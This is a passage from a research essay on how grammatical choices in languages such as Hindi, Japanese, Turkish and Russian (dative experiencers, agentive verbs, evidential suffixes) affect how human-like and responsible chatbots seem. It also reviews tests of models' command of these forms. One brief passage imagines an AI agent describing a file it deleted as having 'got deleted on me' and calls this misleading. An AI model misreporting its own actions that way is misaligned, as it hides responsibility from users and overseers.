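Hindi has pairs that differ only in a small verb, "be" or "do". *Psych Verbs in Ergative Languages*, a posting to a linguistics mailing list, contrasts *pasand honā* (taste be), "like", with *pasand karnā* (taste do), "like" or "choose". The version with "do" suggests a deliberate choice, and the version with "be" suggests a liking that the person did not will. With *mahsūs*, "feeling", deliberateness hardly comes into it, and the difference lies in how consciously the person takes on the feeling:

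- *Mujhe mahsūs huā ki* (to-me feeling was that), "I felt that"
- *Maine mahsūs kiyā ki* (I feeling did that), "I felt that", with more awareness

This pair also avoids a problem with gender. A man writes *maiṁ soctā hūṁ* for "I think" and a woman *maiṁ soctī hūṁ*, so a model that uses the nominative has to present itself as one or the other. *Mujhe lagtā hai* is the same for everyone. A reader who found *maiṁ soctī hūṁ* more human might be picturing a woman. Neither of the *mahsūs* sentences reveals the speaker's gender. Russian has the same problem in the past tense, where "I decided" is *ja rešil* for a man and *ja rešila* for a woman, but not in the present.

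In Icelandic, a dative experiencer still occupies the subject position. *Mér* behaves like a subject in nearly every way except its case, whereas German *mir* passes fewer of the linguistic tests for subjects. One test is whether speakers can leave the word out of an infinitive, as English speakers leave out the subject of "lack" in "I hope not to lack money". Icelandic speakers can do this with *vanta*, "lack", although its subject is never nominative. Hundreds of Icelandic verbs take non-nominative subjects, including verbs for drifting and curdling, which involve no experience. The choice of verb also largely determines the case. Comparing Icelandic with German could help a researcher find out whether readers respond to the case, the subject position or the verb.

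### Feelings that only the speaker can state

Japanese makes a different distinction, between one's own feelings and other people's:

- *Samui* (cold), "I'm cold"
- *Kare wa samu-sō da* (he TOPIC cold-seeming is), "He looks cold"

In Japanese, plain predicates for inner states, such as "happy", "sad", "cold" and "dizzy", generally describe only the speaker. As *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (2025) explains, speakers must add an evidential expression such as "seems" or "appears" when describing someone else. In a question, the plain adjective describes the listener instead, so *samui?* means "are you cold?" The long vowel in Kathmandu Newar switches to the listener in questions in the same way.

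The rule has limits. Uehara and Thepkanjana (2014) describe it as applying to a person's state at the moment of speaking. Liu, in *証拠性に基づいた感情表現の人称制限についての日中対照研究*, a comparison of Japanese and Chinese, finds two ways to avoid it. A speaker can end the sentence with a form that marks it as a judgment, and the narrator of a third-person novel can state directly what a character feels. Liu explains both by evidentiality. Even outside these cases, the rule may be less strict than textbooks suggest, since *Conceptualization of emotion in Japanese* cites corpus data in which *kanashii*, "sad", describes a third person.

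Suppose a user shares some good news and a chatbot replies *ureshii desu*, "I'm happy". Japanese reserves this form for the person who has the feeling, but the reply is no stronger a claim than the English one, because anyone writing about their own happiness uses the same form. The rule prevents speakers from stating other people's feelings as their own knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that they have the feelings they claim for themselves. An actor playing a happy character uses the same adjective. A model that writes correct Japanese has no alternative form for this claim, as with the Tariana verbs that always take the nonvisual evidential.

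A researcher could give the model a choice of forms by asking it to call itself *kono AI*, "this AI". The model could then use plain *ureshii*, as if speaking for itself, or *ureshi-sō*, "seems happy", as if watching from outside. Its choice could still come from style, since a model might imitate a novel's narrator or a company announcement, but the researcher could check whether the choice changes with the model's evidence about its own state.

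Neither *samui* nor *ureshii desu* contains a word for "I", and *samui* can also describe the weather. Anyone who measures how human language sounds by counting first-person pronouns will miss both.

### What a verb implies about its subject

To compare "I decided", "I feel" and "it seems to me", it helps to have a list of what makes a participant an agent. The linguist David Dowty proposed one in 1991, which Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, reviews. Dowty treated "agent" as a cluster of properties instead of a single role. A participant is more agent-like the more of these properties follow from the meaning of the verb alone, whatever the context:

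- volitional involvement in the event or state
- sentience or perception
- causing an event or a change of state in another participant
- movement relative to another participant
- existence independent of the event, which Dowty put in brackets because he was unsure it belonged

The verb "assassinate" guarantees all of these properties for its subject, while "see" guarantees sentience but neither volition nor causation. In these terms, an experiencer has sentience without volition or causation, and an instrument has causation and movement without sentience.

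| Property | "I decided" | "I feel" | "It seems to me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volition | Yes | No | No |
| Sentience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causes a change in another participant | No | No | No |
| Movement | No | No | No |
| Independent existence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"I decided" doesn't count as causing an event, because a person can decide to delete a file and then not do it. "I feel" and "it seems to me" have the same properties on Dowty's list, so replacing the first with the second changes only the case and the tone. "I think" also has the same properties, since thoughts can come to people unbidden. All four rows of the table of constructions therefore compare one experiencer with another. Testing an agent against an experiencer requires a pair such as *pasand karnā* and *pasand honā*, or "I decided" and "it seemed to me".

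Grammatical case could still affect readers even if the verb's meaning stays the same. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), participants rated the subjects of transitive sentences as more agent-like than the objects. Readers might likewise see slightly more control in *ja grušču* than in *mne grustno*. But those experiments compared subjects with objects, and most of the difference could come from the verbs, so the effect of case needs its own test with Russian readers.

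Dowty thought of sentience as a matter of degree and gave computers and intelligent animals as examples. Levin suggests that by sentience he may have meant something close to "having a notion of" a thing. A model that keeps track of a contract clause might meet that weak standard, but few readers will have it in mind when a chatbot writes "I feel sad".

### Less control but no less feeling

By Dowty's count of agent properties, replacing "I decided" with an experiencer construction such as "it seems to me" can only make a model sound less like an agent. The change removes the implication of volition and doesn't add one of sentience, which "I decided" already implies because volition presupposes it.

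The count is probably misleading for machines, because people have long used agentive verbs for them without implying any feeling. "The computer decided to restart" suggests nothing about what the computer feels. "The computer felt uneasy about restarting" is much stranger, and a reader who takes it literally has to imagine a computer with feelings. If a developer trains a model to replace "I decided to stop" with "I felt uneasy about going on", the model will seem to have less agency but more sentience. This is the main objection to using experiencer grammar to reduce anthropomorphism.

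The objection applies to some verbs more than others. Russian speakers often use *mne kažetsja* to mean little more than "probably", much as English speakers use "it seems to me". *Mne grustno* has no such weakened use, so researchers should analyze datives of opinion separately from datives of emotion. Hindi speakers use the same verb, *lagnā*, for opinions and feelings, as in *mujhe lagtā hai*, "it seems to me", and *mujhe ṭhaṇḍ lag rahī hai*, "I am feeling cold". The *mahsūs* pair further complicates the objection because its dative version suggests less awareness than the other version. A Hindi dative might therefore make a model seem a little less sentient, as well as making it seem to have less will.

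There is still a reasonable case for the dative. "I decided to be honest with you" implies that the model considered being dishonest and chose not to be, while "It seems to me that this figure is wrong" implies no such choice. As long as nobody knows whether models make choices in that sense, the dative is the more cautious wording. It also discourages users from holding a program responsible for what its developers did, and users are more likely to act on a mistake about responsibility than on one about whether a chatbot feels uneasy.

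The case is weaker when the model has actually done something. Spanish speakers can use a dative to present their own act as an accident:

- *Borré el archivo* (I-deleted the file), "I deleted the file"
- *Se me borró el archivo* (itself to-me deleted the file), "The file got deleted on me"

If an AI agent ran the delete command as a step in its plan, *se me borró* ("it got deleted on me") would be misleading, whether or not machines have a will. The user needs to know that the agent's command deleted the file, not a disk fault. When a log can confirm an action, plain agentive wording such as *borré* ("I deleted") is better, and it attributes nothing to the agent beyond what the log records.

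Impersonal wording names no experiencer, so it implies neither will nor feeling. German *es scheint* does this cleanly. Russian *kažetsja* and Hindi *lagtā hai* work less well, because a reader will often supply the missing "to me". But impersonal wording also gives the user less information. "The figure appears to be wrong" leaves open whether the doubt is the model's own or comes from a document it has read. It is often best to state the evidence, as in "the figure on page 2 does not match the table on page 5". This needs no experiencer, and the user knows what to check.

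### Agentive wording and blame

The evidence that agentive grammar affects readers comes mostly from studies of accidents. In Fausey and Boroditsky's *How much for a transitive?*, 236 students read about a Mrs. Smith who starts a fire in a restaurant. Some read that "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", and others that "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". Students who read the first, agentive version blamed her more (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689).

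A second study with 179 students tested whether the wording affected the payment directly or only through blame. The students learned that an independent panel had already rated Mrs. Smith's blame as low, medium or high. The panel's rating had a large effect, but at any given rating the agentive wording still raised the payment, from $578 to $731 on average.

In a third study, 589 people judged the moment at the 2004 Super Bowl when Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Most had seen the video before, and in two of the three conditions they watched it again. Those who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39 percent of the blame, while those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30 percent. The effect was about the same with and without the video. This matters for chatbots because it suggests that wording can influence people even when they can see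 what happened.

The effect may vary in strength between languages. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two studies with the original materials and confirmed the results with English speakers in the United States. With Croatian students, the agentive wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. The two groups differed in more than language, so grammar may not be the reason. Still, anyone planning to use Hindi or Russian should measure the effect in that language rather than assume the English figures apply.

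People's own wording also correlates with their judgments. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports that participants who described an event with transitive verbs tended to assign higher financial responsibility. They also used such verbs more when they thought the act was intentional, so their judgment may have influenced their wording. This is a reason to assign wordings at random in chatbot experiments instead of comparing the wordings models happen to produce.

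Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested how the wording used to describe an AI's error affects whom people hold responsible. Their 122 participants, all from psychology and linguistics classes, read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice on treating a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the instrument version the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Participants then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100, along with their own experience with AI.

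Participants' average rating of the AI's responsibility was almost the same in both versions, 49.9 for the agent and 49.1 for the instrument. But participants with less AI experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, while those with more experience did not (z = 2.13, p = 0.032). Petersen and Almor conclude that experience protects people from this effect by making them less inclined to anthropomorphize.

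Petersen and Almor's statistical model also indicates that the agent version lowered the company's responsibility, particularly among the more experienced participants. But the raw average was slightly higher for the agent version (72.1) than for the instrument version (69.3). They caution that averages are a poor guide to such unevenly spread ratings, but a finding that depends this much on the choice of analysis needs replication. "More experienced" is relative, since the median participant rated their own experience at 10 out of 100.

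The versions also differed in more than grammar. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" advice based on "what it knew". In the instrument version, it "was designed to provide" advice based on the company's data. Trying and knowing sound human in themselves, and the instrument version mentions the company more prominently. The experiment shows that these agentive wordings combined can affect some readers, but it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the subject position.

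None of these studies used a dative experiencer. "The candle toppled" removes Mrs. Smith from the clause, which makes it closer to *es scheint* than to *mir scheint*. The studies measured blame and payment, but not whether readers thought anyone had feelings. They support the claim that less agentive wording can make someone seem less responsible, but they don't show how it affects whether someone seems sentient.

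### Scoring a report

Two existing schemes can help score a model's wording. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression that can make a system seem human, such as expressions of intention, emotion, vulnerability and embodiment. The types come from 395 exchanges collected from news stories, research and social media. The paper also offers five broader questions to ask of a text: whether it suggests internal states, a social position, a material existence, autonomy or communication skills.

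The taxonomy is deliberately broad, so even cautious wording can count as human-sounding. Hedges such as "maybe" and "not quite sure" count as expressions of self-assessment because they suggest that the system knows its own limits. "I'm just a language model!" also counts because it implies that the system can compare itself with others. "It seems to me" would qualify as a hedge and probably as an expression of perspective. The taxonomy does not rank its types, so it cannot show whether a hedge sounds more or less human than a claim of sadness.

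*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents AnthroBench, an automated test that covers 14 behaviors and briefly defines each one. Agency is the capacity to set goals explicitly, take deliberate actions and produce noticeable outcomes. Emotions are strong feelings that result from circumstances, mood or relationships. Sentience means being conscious and open to sensations. One model plays a user for five turns, and three other models judge each reply for 13 of the behaviors. A behavior counts as present if two of the three judges find it. A word count measures the last behavior, the use of first-person pronouns.

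AnthroBench puts agency in the same category as emotions and desires, "internal states", while sentience belongs to "personhood". A category total would therefore mix the two things that an experiencer construction may push in opposite directions. Researchers should use the individual behaviors and keep two separate scales:

- **Agency:** 0 for no action by the model, 1 for an action without a stated choice ("I checked clause 7"), 2 for an explicit choice, goal or effort
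- **Experience:** 0 for none, 1 for an opinion or appearance ("it seems to me"), 2 for a feeling or sensation

Suppose a German chatbot has read a rental contract and wants to warn the user about clause 7. It could write:

- *Ich habe beschlossen, Sie vor Klausel 7 zu warnen*, "I have decided to warn you about clause 7"
- *Mir ist bei Klausel 7 nicht wohl* (to-me is at clause 7 not well), "I am uneasy about clause 7"
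- *Bei Klausel 7 ist Vorsicht angebracht* (at clause 7 is caution appropriate), "Clause 7 calls for caution"

| Wording | Agency | Experience | Types in the taxonomy | Behaviors in AnthroBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have decided" | 2 | 0 | Intention | Agency, first-person pronoun |
| *Mir ist nicht wohl* | 0 | 2 | Emotions, vulnerability | Emotions, first-person pronoun |
| "Calls for caution" | 0 | 0 | Perspectives | None |

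If the agency and experience scores were added together, the agentive and dative versions would both total 2, and a researcher would conclude that the dative makes no difference. Separate scores show that the dative lowers agency and raises experience. The milder *mir scheint Klausel 7 bedenklich*, "clause 7 seems questionable to me", would score 0 for agency and 1 for experience, a lower total than either. The impersonal version scores lowest, though by the taxonomy's standards even recommending caution suggests a point of view.

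Some of these scores are debatable. The zero for experience in "I have decided" follows AnthroBench's instructions that judges take a message at face value and not draw inferences from it. Someone who follows Dowty would give it at least a 1, because deciding presupposes sentience. AnthroBench's definition of emotions requires "strong feelings", so a judge could reasonably find *nicht wohl* too mild. Raters need to settle such rules before they start scoring. Even a high score for experience doesn't show whether the model has any such state, because that requires evidence from its internals.

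A single sentence may not show the whole effect of a wording. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four models from 2024 for 14 anthropomorphic behaviors and found that nine of them, when they appeared, first did so after the opening reply at least half the time. A model that had shown one of these behaviors was also more likely to show others in its next turn. A researcher could use each of the three German sentences as the opening reply, then score the model's replies over the next four turns. If *mir ist nicht wohl* led to more talk of feelings later, scoring only that sentence would underestimate its effect. The same check would be useful for prompts that request datives.

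The scores also need checking against readers' impressions. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people each talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to show many or few of the behaviors. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the version with many behaviors averaged 4 and the version with few averaged 3.25. This supports the test as a whole, but the two versions differed in many behaviors at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of agency or emotion. Researchers could ask readers of the German sentences to rate separately how far the system chose what to do and how far it felt something.

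Both schemes come from English data, and DeVrio and colleagues expect anthropomorphism to differ across languages and cultures. The raters, whether people or models, have to work in the original language, because translating the replies into English first would turn both *mne grustno* and *ja grušču* into "I am sad" and erase the contrast under study. The pronoun count also needs to include forms such as *mne*, *mujhe* and *mir*, and to handle Japanese sentences that leave the speaker unstated.

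## Testing whether a model commands the grammar

Some language models put *-DI* on nearly every Turkish past-tense verb. Such a model uses the suffix both for a fact it found in the uploaded contract and for a guess, so readers can't use the suffix to tell them apart. A researcher who studied the model's self-reports would find no link between suffix and evidence, and might wrongly conclude that the model can't identify its sources when it only has poor Turkish. Researchers therefore need to establish that a model can use a marker by rule in sentences about ordinary events, where the speaker's evidence is not in dispute, before they interpret that marker in its self-reports.

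### Trusted and untrusted sources in Turkish

The closest thing to such a check is the experiment by Karakaş and Şimşek. They gave 75 native speakers of Turkish sentences with the last word missing. Every sentence named an outside source, which was either one that people tend to trust or one that they don't:

- *Belediyenin SMS uyarısına göre sular ...*, "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..."
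- *Yan binadaki teyzenin dediğine göre sular ...*, "According to the lady next door, the water ..."

Other trusted sources included the Official Gazette and a hospital notice, and the untrusted ones included an anonymous Telegram group and a passerby. Each person completed 20 sentences of each kind and 20 fillers. About 71 percent of the completions ended in one of the two suffixes. Of these, *-DI* made up 67.7 percent after trusted sources and 51.8 percent after untrusted ones. The effect remained when the researchers compared only sentences with matching content.

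Karakaş and Şimşek then tested ten models on 200 sentences, half with each kind of source, in three formats. In the open format, the model could fill the gap with any verb. In the past-tense format, the researchers also asked for a past tense. In the choice format, the model picked between option A, a verb with *-DI*, and option B, the same verb with *-mIş*. They gave each model each sentence three times. The table compares the human participants with three of the models. "Usable" answers contain one of the two suffixes or, in the choice format, a clear choice between them.

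| | Format | Usable | *-DI*, trusted | *-DI*, untrusted | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Open | 71.0% | 67.7% | 51.8% | 15.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Open | 64.5% | 98.5% | 88.9% | 9.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Past tense | 96.0% | 97.9% | 84.5% | 13.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Choice | 96.5% | 78.9% | 66.3% | 12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open | 47.2% | 98.8% | 91.9% | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Past tense | 91.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% | 2.2 |
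| Gemma-2-9B | Choice | 100.0% | 60.0% | 44.0% | 16.0 |
| Orbita | Open | 40.3% | 67.5% | 81.5% | −14.0 |
| Orbita | Past tense | 22.0% | 76.0% | 57.9% | 18.1 |
| Orbita | Choice | 100.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 7.0 |

Google's Gemma-3-27B shifted in the same direction as people in every format. A Turkish-adapted version of Gemma-2-9B did too, but the size of its shift varied widely between formats. Orbita used *-DI* less often for untrusted sources in two formats, as people do, but more often in the open format.

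For the other seven models, 75 to 100 percent of answers in the open format were unusable, and at least two thirds were still unusable when the prompt asked for a past tense. Trendyol-LLM-7B produced no usable answer in either format and then picked *-mIş* every time in the choice format. Not every unusable answer is an error. People also completed 29 percent of the sentences without either suffix, so Gemma-3-27B's 35.5 percent in the open format is not far from the human rate.

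With ten models, a few differences will look significant by chance, so Karakaş and Şimşek adjusted the p values in the choice format for the number of tests. None stayed below 0.05. The lowest, for a model its developer had adapted for Turkish astrology, rose from 0.019 to 0.173. Gemma-3-27B's rose from 0.054 to 0.381.

### Is there a gap between people and models?

Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the models' sensitivity to trust is unstable and often reversed, which leaves "a clear human–LLM gap". That conclusion is fair for most of the ten models, but it seems too harsh for Gemma-3-27B.

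The choice format could easily have missed an effect as large as the one found in people. It used 100 sentences for each kind of source, while the human result is based on more than 2,000 answers. A model that behaved like the participants would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of passing the corrected test. Gemma-2-9B moved by 16.0 points, slightly more than people did, but still failed the test.

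The choice format also has an accuracy score, which counts *-DI* as correct for trusted sources and *-mIş* for untrusted ones. The models scored at most 58 percent, which Karakaş and Şimşek describe as close to chance. But the human answers also score 58 percent when marked the same way. People have only a mild tendency to follow this rule, so a model that followed it perfectly would be less like them.

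In the past-tense format, Gemma-3-27B's result is fairly solid. Its p value of 0.0015 would remain significant even if multiplied by ten to allow for all the models. The open-format p values are less reliable because they count the three repeats of each sentence as separate answers, although a model at such a low temperature mostly repeats itself. Dividing the counts by three raises Gemma-3-27B's p value from 0.00007 to about 0.03 and Orbita's to well above 0.05, so Orbita's reversal may be noise.

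Gemma-3-27B differs from people more clearly in how often it uses *-mIş* at all. When it chose its own words, the model wrote *-DI* about nine times in ten even for an untrusted source, while people did so about half the time. When it was given both verbs to choose from, it used *-mIş* much more often. The model may have a better command of *-mIş* than its own writing shows, but *-DI* was option A in every question, so the increase could also come from the tendency models often have to choose a particular letter.

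Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, show how strong this preference can be. They asked 19 models which of two Ukrainian sentences was correct, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times in less than 5 percent of cases, so they almost always repeated the letter. One 12-billion-parameter model appeared 85 percent accurate but chose the same sentence in both orders for only 19 percent of the pairs. In the Turkish experiment, the model Novus chose *-DI* for 98 or 99 percent of sentences of both kinds, and the results can't show whether it preferred the suffix or the letter A. A fixed preference for A could hide a difference between trusted and untrusted sources, though it would not create one.

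### How much each suffix reveals

The shift in points is one way to compare people with the best model. Another is to ask how much a reader learns about the source from seeing the suffix. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally common, a reader who doesn't know which kind a sentence had is missing exactly one bit of information. Let *p*₁ be the share of *-DI* after trusted sources, *p*₂ the share after untrusted ones and *p* the average of the two. The suffix then supplies

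*I* = *H*(*p*) − ½[*H*(*p*₁) + *H*(*p*₂)]

bits, where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) measures how unpredictable a choice between two options is.

For people, *p*₁ is 0.677 and *p*₂ is 0.518, so *I* = 0.972 − 0.953 = 0.019 bits. For Gemma-3-27B in the past-tense format, *p*₁ is 0.979 and *p*₂ is 0.845, so *I* = 0.429 − 0.384 = 0.045 bits. Both figures are tiny, and a reader who guessed "trusted" after every *-DI* and "untrusted" after every *-mIş* would be right for 58 percent of the human answers and 57 percent of the model's.

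The model's suffixes carry more information than people's, even though its shift is smaller (13.4 points against 15.9), because it rarely wrote *-mIş*. It did so for 17 of 192 sentences, and 15 of those had an untrusted source, so its *-mIş* is a strong clue that the source is untrusted. But the figure depends on very few sentences. If three more of the trusted sentences had ended in *-mIş*, the result would have been 0.021 bits, about the same as for people. In the choice format it was 0.014 bits. The calculation shows only that the model and people are of the same order at marking trust, not that the model is better.

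Even if a model marked the trustworthiness of its own sources as well as Turkish speakers mark other people's, a user could learn little from the suffix on a single verb in a self-report. A researcher would need hundreds of answers to detect the pattern.

### What the Turkish experiment leaves open

All 200 sentences reported hearsay. The textbook rule calls for *-mIş* in all of them, but people preferred *-DI* even when the news came from the lady next door, so there is no item that a model could get clearly wrong. The experiment varied how much people trust a source. It did not vary whether the speaker saw the event, inferred it or heard about it, and researchers would need that distinction if they wanted a model to mark what it read and what it guessed. A model could pass this test and still use *-DI* and *-mIş* at random for seen and inferred events.

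A model could also fail this test while knowing the suffixes well. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a large test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and a model that can't rank a municipality above a neighbor as a source has no basis for marking the difference with a suffix. Karakaş and Şimşek briefly examined whether two models distinguish such sources internally. Gemma-3-27B's attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words, differed consistently between trusted and untrusted sources, while Gemma-2-9B's did not. They caution that the phrases naming the sources also differed in length, which alone could produce such a difference.

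Six of the ten models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and the largest had 32 billion, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial chatbots of 2026. None of the models had to describe itself, and no sentence required first-person *-mIş*, as in "it turns out I was wrong". TurBLiMP, the main benchmark of Turkish grammar, covers 16 phenomena but not evidentiality.

### Rarer languages

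Tariana and Quechua distinguish more kinds of evidence than Turkish does, but models have seen far less text in them. *Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (Vasselli, Martínez Peguero and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 13 languages, including Quechua and Shipibo-Konibo but not Tariana. In one task, a model had to choose the missing word of a Spanish sentence, first without and then with a translation of the whole sentence into the Indigenous language. If its accuracy rose, it must have understood some of the translation.

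| Language | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | +45 | +34 | +36 |
| Guarani | +42 | +40 | +23 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | +11 | +8 | +11 |
| Rarámuri | −1 | 0 | +3 |

The percentage-point gains show that these models could read a fair amount of Quechua and a little Shipibo-Konibo. A model can recognize a language without understanding it. GPT-4.1 correctly identified Wayuunaiki, a language of Colombia and Venezuela, for 92 percent of sentences but gained nothing from reading them.

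Understanding a noun in a Quechua sentence is also much easier than using the language's evidential endings. Vasselli and colleagues tested grammatical features such as tense and person in only two of the languages, Nahuatl and Bribri, and neither test included evidentials. The three models in the table scored between 55 and 66 percent on Nahuatl, where guessing would give 27, and between 25 and 29 percent on Bribri, a language of Costa Rica, where guessing would give 22. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better, but it would be rash to assume that any of them can write correct Shipibo-Konibo evidentials.

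No published test of Quechua evidentials in language models seems to exist, and such a test would face two extra difficulties. The direct marker *-mi* is common in the Peruvian variety that *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024) examines but almost absent from many Bolivian ones, so a model that leaves it out may simply be writing Bolivian Quechua. The other difficulty is that a tokenizer splits text into tokens, the pieces that the model works with, and these needn't match the grammar. *QuechuaTok* (2026) warns that a tokenizer may store a long word like *rima-nkichik-mi* (speak-you.all-DIRECT, "you all speak") as a single token. The model then doesn't receive *-mi* as a separate unit in that word.

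The outlook is worse for Tibetan. On *TLUE*, a benchmark of general knowledge and safety in Tibetan, most models scored below random guessing (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *Towards the Roof of the World* (2026) lists later Tibetan resources, including a benchmark of Buddhist texts and a 17-task benchmark that also covers Mongolian and Uyghur. These benchmarks measure abilities that a model would need before it would make sense to test whether it can choose between egophoric and direct forms.

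### Korean and Japanese

Models have plenty of Korean text to learn from. In Kim, Kim and colleagues' *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (2025), o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 81 percent of 1,524 questions from Korean grammar exams, while people answered 63 percent correctly. The benchmark has 16 categories, but none for evidential endings, and a model with good general grammar may still not command a particular form. The 19 models that Babarytskyi and colleagues tested in Ukrainian averaged 95 percent on subject-verb agreement, but they preferred the correct form of a name for addressing someone in only 15 percent of pairs. Three of them, which had extra training on Ukrainian text, scored 51 to 58 percent on that form, so the others had probably seen too little of it. Models could do poorly on an uncommon evidential for the same reason.

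Japanese allows a direct test, based on the rule that a speaker needs an evidential to describe someone else's feelings. *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* compares the probabilities that six models of 7 to 10 billion parameters assign to sentences that follow or break this rule. Only Weblab gave every grammatical type of sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical type, which pairs "my mother" with a plain feeling adjective.

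The tokenizer may be partly responsible for this failure. For Meta's Llama 3, the incorrect plain form was about five times less surprising than the evidential one. But for some adjectives, including *ureshii* ("happy"), its tokenizer splits part of the evidential form into individual bytes, which makes that form look extremely improbable. When the researchers kept only adjectives without this problem, the evidential form was instead about three times less surprising than the plain one.

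Even so, the chat version of Llama 3 didn't apply the grammar that the base model seemed to have learned. The researchers asked it 100 times to translate "My mother is cold", with an adjective that its tokenizer handles well, and it never produced an evidential. The English sentence has none either, which may have made the mistake more likely. A test that only compares probabilities would have missed this, so a screening test also has to include text the model generates.

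### Experiencer case

Urdu has the same dative experiencers as Hindi. Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues (2025), in *UrBLiMP*, tested them with 405 pairs of sentences like these:

- *Mujhe yeh blog post pasand āyā* (to-me this blog post liking came), "I liked this blog post"
- *Maiṁ yeh blog post pasand āyā*, the same with nominative "I", which is ungrammatical

Native speakers chose the correct sentence 94 percent of the time. Llama-3-8B gave it the higher probability in 98 percent of pairs. Gemma-3-27B, the model that did best in Turkish, did so in only 56 percent, where chance is 50 percent. It did well on other Urdu grammar, scoring 94 percent on the rules for marking the subjects of past actions, so the weakness seems specific to experiencers and a few other constructions.

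That figure is for the instruction-tuned version, which Google trained further to follow instructions and chat. The base version scored 84 percent. Babarytskyi and colleagues also found that instruction tuning lowered the scores of five out of six multilingual models on Ukrainian grammar when they compared probabilities. Chat training may damage the grammar, or it may only make the probability of a sentence outside any conversation a poor guide to what the model writes. To find out, a researcher could ask the chat version to say in Urdu that it liked a blog post, and see whether it writes *mujhe* or *maiṁ*.

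Georgian has a construction that combines both kinds of grammar. In its perfect, which expresses that the speaker has evidence of a completed event, the subject takes the dative:

- *Mama-s sakhl-i aushenebia* (father-DATIVE house-NOMINATIVE has.built), "Father has evidently built a house"

The father here is an agent despite his case. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, Gallagher and Heyer (2026) had seven models choose among three case forms in 50 such sentences. When the researchers compared whole-sentence probabilities, six models picked the dative subject 14 to 34 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The largest model, mGPT-ka, reached 78 percent. It has only 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so larger models might well master the construction.

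### A screening test

A short test could settle whether a given model is fit for an experiment on self-reports. For Turkish, it might use 40 everyday events, each in three versions. In every version, Zeynep tells a friend that Ali broke a glass, and the model supplies the verb:

- **Witnessed:** Zeynep watched the glass slip from Ali's hand. She should say *kır-dı*.
- **Inferred:** Zeynep came home to find broken glass in the bin and a bandage on Ali's finger. She should say *kır-mış*.
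- **Reported:** Ali's sister, whom Zeynep trusts, told her about it. She should say *kır-mış*.

Only people appear in these stories, because nobody has settled which marker is correct for a model's own states. The informant is always trustworthy, so that differences in trust aren't confused with differences in the type of evidence. In Cuzco Quechua, each of the three versions would need a different marker.

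The model should answer once in its own words, with an instruction to use the past tense, and once by choosing between the two verbs. The choice should be presented twice, with the order of the verbs reversed the second time. A model that picks the same verb both times in fewer than 60 percent of these pairs, the threshold Babarytskyi and colleagues use, is choosing by the verbs' position. Repeats of the same item count as one answer.

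A fixed pass mark such as 90 percent correct would be a mistake, since native speakers might not reach it. In the photograph study by Ünal and colleagues, Turkish speakers' use of *-DI* differed by only 37 points between events they saw and events they had to infer. It is better to give the same stories to native speakers and require two things of the model:

- **Contrast:** its gap in *-DI* between witnessed events and the other two types is at least three quarters of the speakers' gap
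- **Base rate:** its overall share of *-DI* is within 15 points of theirs

The exact numbers are a matter of judgment, but both requirements are necessary. In the past-tense format of the trust experiment, Gemma-3-27B would have met the first, with 84 percent of the human shift, but failed the second, because it used *-DI* in 91 percent of its answers, while people used it in 60 percent. If a model writes *-mIş* so rarely, the absence of *-mIş* from a self-report means little. Checking the base rate also identifies a model that always writes *-mIş*, even though such a model would get two thirds of these items right.

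Two native speakers who haven't seen the answer key should review the items before the test. Babarytskyi and colleagues did this with a quarter of their Ukrainian pairs and removed a whole group of items when both reviewers rejected the key. The reviewers should also read some of the model's free answers, in case the model attaches the right suffix to otherwise bad Turkish. For Quechua, they have to speak the variety being tested.

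Experiencer constructions need a simpler check. The model writes 50 sentences with verbs that take a dative experiencer and 50 with verbs that don't, so it can't pass by using the dative everywhere. Since Urdu speakers scored 94 percent on the pairs, 90 percent correct on each kind is a reasonable pass mark. The test has to use the same version of the model that will later report on itself, because the two versions of Gemma-3-27B scored 28 points apart on the same Urdu sentences.

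## Separating the grammar from the rest of the language

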